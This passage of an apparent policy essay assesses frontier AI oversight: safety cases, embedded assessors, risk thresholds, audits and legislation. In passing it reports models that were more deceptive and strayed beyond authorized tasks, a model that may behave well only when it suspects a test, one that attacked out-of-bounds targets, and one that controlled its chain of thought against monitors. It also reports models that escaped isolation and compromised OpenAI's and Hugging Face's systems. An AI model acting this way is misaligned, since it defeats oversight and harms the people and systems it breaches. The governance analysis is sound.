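
A few weeks later, OpenAI did hold back a release because of its internal standard. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the model, and that safety chief Saachi Jain said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which Reuters cited, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

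A genuine safety analysis should sometimes change a decision, and here the alignment tests led the company to shelve a flagship model. This is good evidence that self-imposed standards can matter, because shelving such a model is expensive and a company that only wanted to look careful could have found a cheaper way.

It is weaker evidence about how strict the standard is. An outsider could confirm that the model did not appear in October, but to judge the standard they would need the model's scores, the pass mark, and the original Astra's scores on the same tests. Perhaps GPT-6.1 was much worse than Astra, or perhaps OpenAI had raised the pass mark since September and Astra, which people were already using, would have failed too.

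Customers can try a released model and researchers can publish what they find, but the developer holds nearly all the evidence about a shelved one. OpenAI could make its refusals to release a model more informative by publishing the tests the model failed alongside the results of the last model that passed. That would reveal few secrets and give the next release published results to improve on.

Because the decision was internal, the same leaders could have decided otherwise. A standard that works when managers want it to is useful, but the people it protects cannot rely on it when managers are under more pressure.

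### Safety cases that start before the release

A safety case would help with the missing evidence. It requires the company to connect each test result to the claim it supports, so a reviewer can see which claims have little evidence. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and regulators in several other industries have since adopted it.

But Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly argue for safety only at release, and a developer that starts so late may produce "paper safety", as the Nimrod's contractors did. They also found an AI template that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The weakness is often in that missing argument. In Astra's case, the fact that the model attacked no planted targets supports the claim that it will not attack real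 ones only if its good behaviour wasn't due to suspecting a test.

They also point out that each AI developer has to decide for itself what its safety case must prove, a problem that better writing cannot solve. Carmakers can derive safety requirements from an international standard, and offshore energy operators have a legal duty to produce safety cases, but AI developers have no comparable standards.

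OpenAI has answered part of the criticism about timing. On 28 September, the day the news about GPT-6.1 broke, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. These guidelines would require structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

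*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety rules for training. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident.

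The dissent report is probably the best of these ideas, because it gives somebody the job of finding evidence against safety. The automatic pause is also good because it works even when everyone is busy. An individual veto is more useful than a vote, but all the veto holders work for the company that wants the model. The paper also reports that the leaders in charge of a run are directly responsible for its safety case, and that safety counts in performance reviews. How much this helps depends on whether the company rewards a manager who stops a run as much as one who finishes it.

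The guidelines also start later than Feakins and colleagues would like. They begin at reinforcement learning, after a model has learned most of what it knows from text, when filtering the original training data is no longer easy.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method can be transferred so easily. An engineer first draws a boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, the safety case omits risks that the designer is responsible for, and if it is too wide, the designer becomes responsible for things it cannot control. The engineer then states the conditions in which the system will operate. Both steps are straightforward for a pump but much harder for an agent that can write its own tools, contact other agents, and may run on a customer's computers. Long argues that developers run into unsolved scientific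 questions as soon as they try to apply the method.

That seems right for a claim that a model is safe in general. Narrower claims are more manageable. For example, a developer could argue that a model cannot reach the internet from a particular training environment, and a reviewer could test that argument. OpenAI's guidelines emphasize this kind of containment, which may be the first part of a safety case that AI developers can make rigorous.

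### Reviewers with access

Outside review addresses two of the gaps, that the developer judges itself and that the evidence is hidden. How well it does so depends on what reviewers can see, who can dismiss them, and whether they are allowed to publish an unwelcome result.

AISI and Apollo tested Astra mostly from the outside and in a hurry. An embedded assessor works inside the company for longer, with access to its staff and systems. Charnock and others argue in a September 2026 paper, listed by GovAI, that this allows deeper and more flexible assessment of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. For example, no one can judge from outside whether staff respond to an alert from Astra's monitoring in five minutes or the next morning.

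On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot in which they are to evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover the right subjects, including dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, "cool off periods" and publication. But OpenAI still chooses who gets access. If it can also narrow an assessor's scope after a bad first report, or decline to renew the arrangement, the assessor has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports in some cases, and the same questions about access, scope and renewal apply there.

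The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported this month. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. Until then, each auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but auditors of British military safety cases did the same and missed unsound arguments. Even the January standards may not help auditors much in judging how much risk is too much. An auditor of internal controls can confirm that the Safety Advisory Group met, saw the right documents and recorded its reasons, and still have no basis for saying that it reached the wrong answer.

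An auditor could do more by asking for the record of rejected safeguards and rechecking a few. If a company rejected a monitor because it would cost $10 million a year, the auditor could get another estimate. This work requires engineers as well as accountants, and the auditor needs the right to report a disagreement to someone other than the managers who made the decision.

### A number for acceptable risk

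HSE's tolerability limits rule out some risks in British industry whatever it would cost to reduce them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider a similar approach for AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. This limits the likelihood of harm, which is what people care about. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level, limits only what a model can do and does not establish how likely anyone is to be hurt.

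The risk is hard to estimate well enough to compare with the limit. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a model enables a catastrophic cyberattack. The developer estimates that 50 capable groups will try each year, that 1 in 100 will get past the safeguards, that 1 in 100 of those will build a working attack, and that defenders will fail to stop 1 in 100 of those attacks. Multiplying these figures gives 1 in 20,000, which is half the limit.

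Suppose each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, which would be quite accurate for guesses about criminals. The table shows how these errors change the result.

| Error in the estimates | Yearly chance of a catastrophic attack | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| One figure is three times too low | 1 in 6,700 | No |
| Two figures are three times too low | 1 in 2,200 | No |
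| All four figures are three times too low | 1 in 250 | No |
| All four figures are three times too high | 1 in 1.6 million | Yes |

A developer that wants to release its model can pass by choosing slightly optimistic figures, without saying anything plainly false. A critic can likewise fail the developer with slightly pessimistic ones.

Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators should explore setting risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. This is a sensible compromise, but it moves the guesswork to an earlier stage, since somebody still has to decide which capability corresponds to a risk of 1 in 10,000.

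A third kind of limit would apply to the safeguards. A regulator could require a monitor to catch at least 95 percent of planted sabotage attempts, or bar a release if a model attacks out-of-bounds targets in more than 1 percent of a fixed set of simulations. Testers can measure both. Astra's rate of 2 in 500 would probably meet the second limit, but its rate of 60 in 499 under different instructions would not, so the rule would also have to specify the instructions. We learn less about the chance of catastrophe from limits like these, but a company can fail them. OpenAI could begin by publishing the limit it already claims to have for the loss of monitoring.

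### Courts and legislators

On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, California sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Unlike a voluntary arrangement, a lawsuit allows a court to make a company hand over documents and to impose a remedy. OpenAI has already described much of what happened in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals. It says that OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards to allow full testing of their cyber abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The dispute may therefore be about what OpenAI should have foreseen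 and what further precautions it should have taken, which are close to the questions a British or Australian court asks under a duty to minimize risk.

A judgment in the case could be an early ruling on what reasonable containment of a powerful model involves. But the parties could settle, as AstraZeneca and the European Commission did, and leave the standard undefined. Courts also act after the harm, and by the time they rule, the models in question could be several generations old. And because the break-in happened during OpenAI's internal testing, a judgment might give little guidance on when a company may release a model to the public.

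Legislators can act earlier. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory, capability-based safety rules from Congress, and for state laws until Congress acts. A company has a legitimate reason to want this, since a rule that also binds its rivals reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful. But "capability-based" only describes when a duty begins, so a law could require every developer of a Critical model to have safeguards and still let each one decide when they are sufficient.

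Another American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), goes much further. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, much as they do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, an arrangement modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

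In theory, this would close most of the gaps in the Astra decision. The weak point is the timetable, which would give the agencies six months to publish the levels. Defining a dangerous capability in that time seems possible, since companies have already drafted definitions. Deciding which safeguards are good enough is harder. Even AISI, after three years of testing models, is still working out best practice. The agencies might copy whatever the leading companies do now, including the parts that don't work well.

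### Should the standard stay open?

The best argument for vague wording is that early rules may specify the wrong safeguard. Suppose that, when GPT-5.5 was the latest model, a legislature had decided that a developer complied if a monitor read its model's chain of thought. The rule would have looked sound because GPT-5.5 could seldom control what it wrote there. Two generations later, Astra could control it most of the time. A developer could still have complied using a safeguard that was becoming less useful, and would have had less reason to pay for a better one, such as a monitor that reads the model's internal activity.

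Tests also become outdated. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from more recent security flaws. OpenAI is also retiring two of its three older tests for the most dangerous biological capabilities. A statute that named any of these tests would soon need amending. The Delaney Clause shows how long a legislature can take to amend a statute, even when the science behind it is plainly out of date.

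OpenAI proposes to handle this by agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience, and strengthening the rules as capabilities change. That is reasonable as long as someone is required to strengthen them, because companies and legislators both tend to postpone revisions that nobody has scheduled.

But the argument for flexibility applies mainly to the measures, and much less to the other gaps. A legislature doesn't need to know which monitor will work best in 2028 to pass a law that requires a company to write down its pass mark before testing and show a qualified outsider the full evidence, and that penalizes it for concealing a known failure. The legislature could leave the tests and limits to a regulator, with an expiry date on each. If the regulator had not renewed or replaced a limit by that date, the old limit could stay in force for existing models, while new models waited for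 the regulator's decision. Developers would then have a strong reason to help the regulator finish on time.
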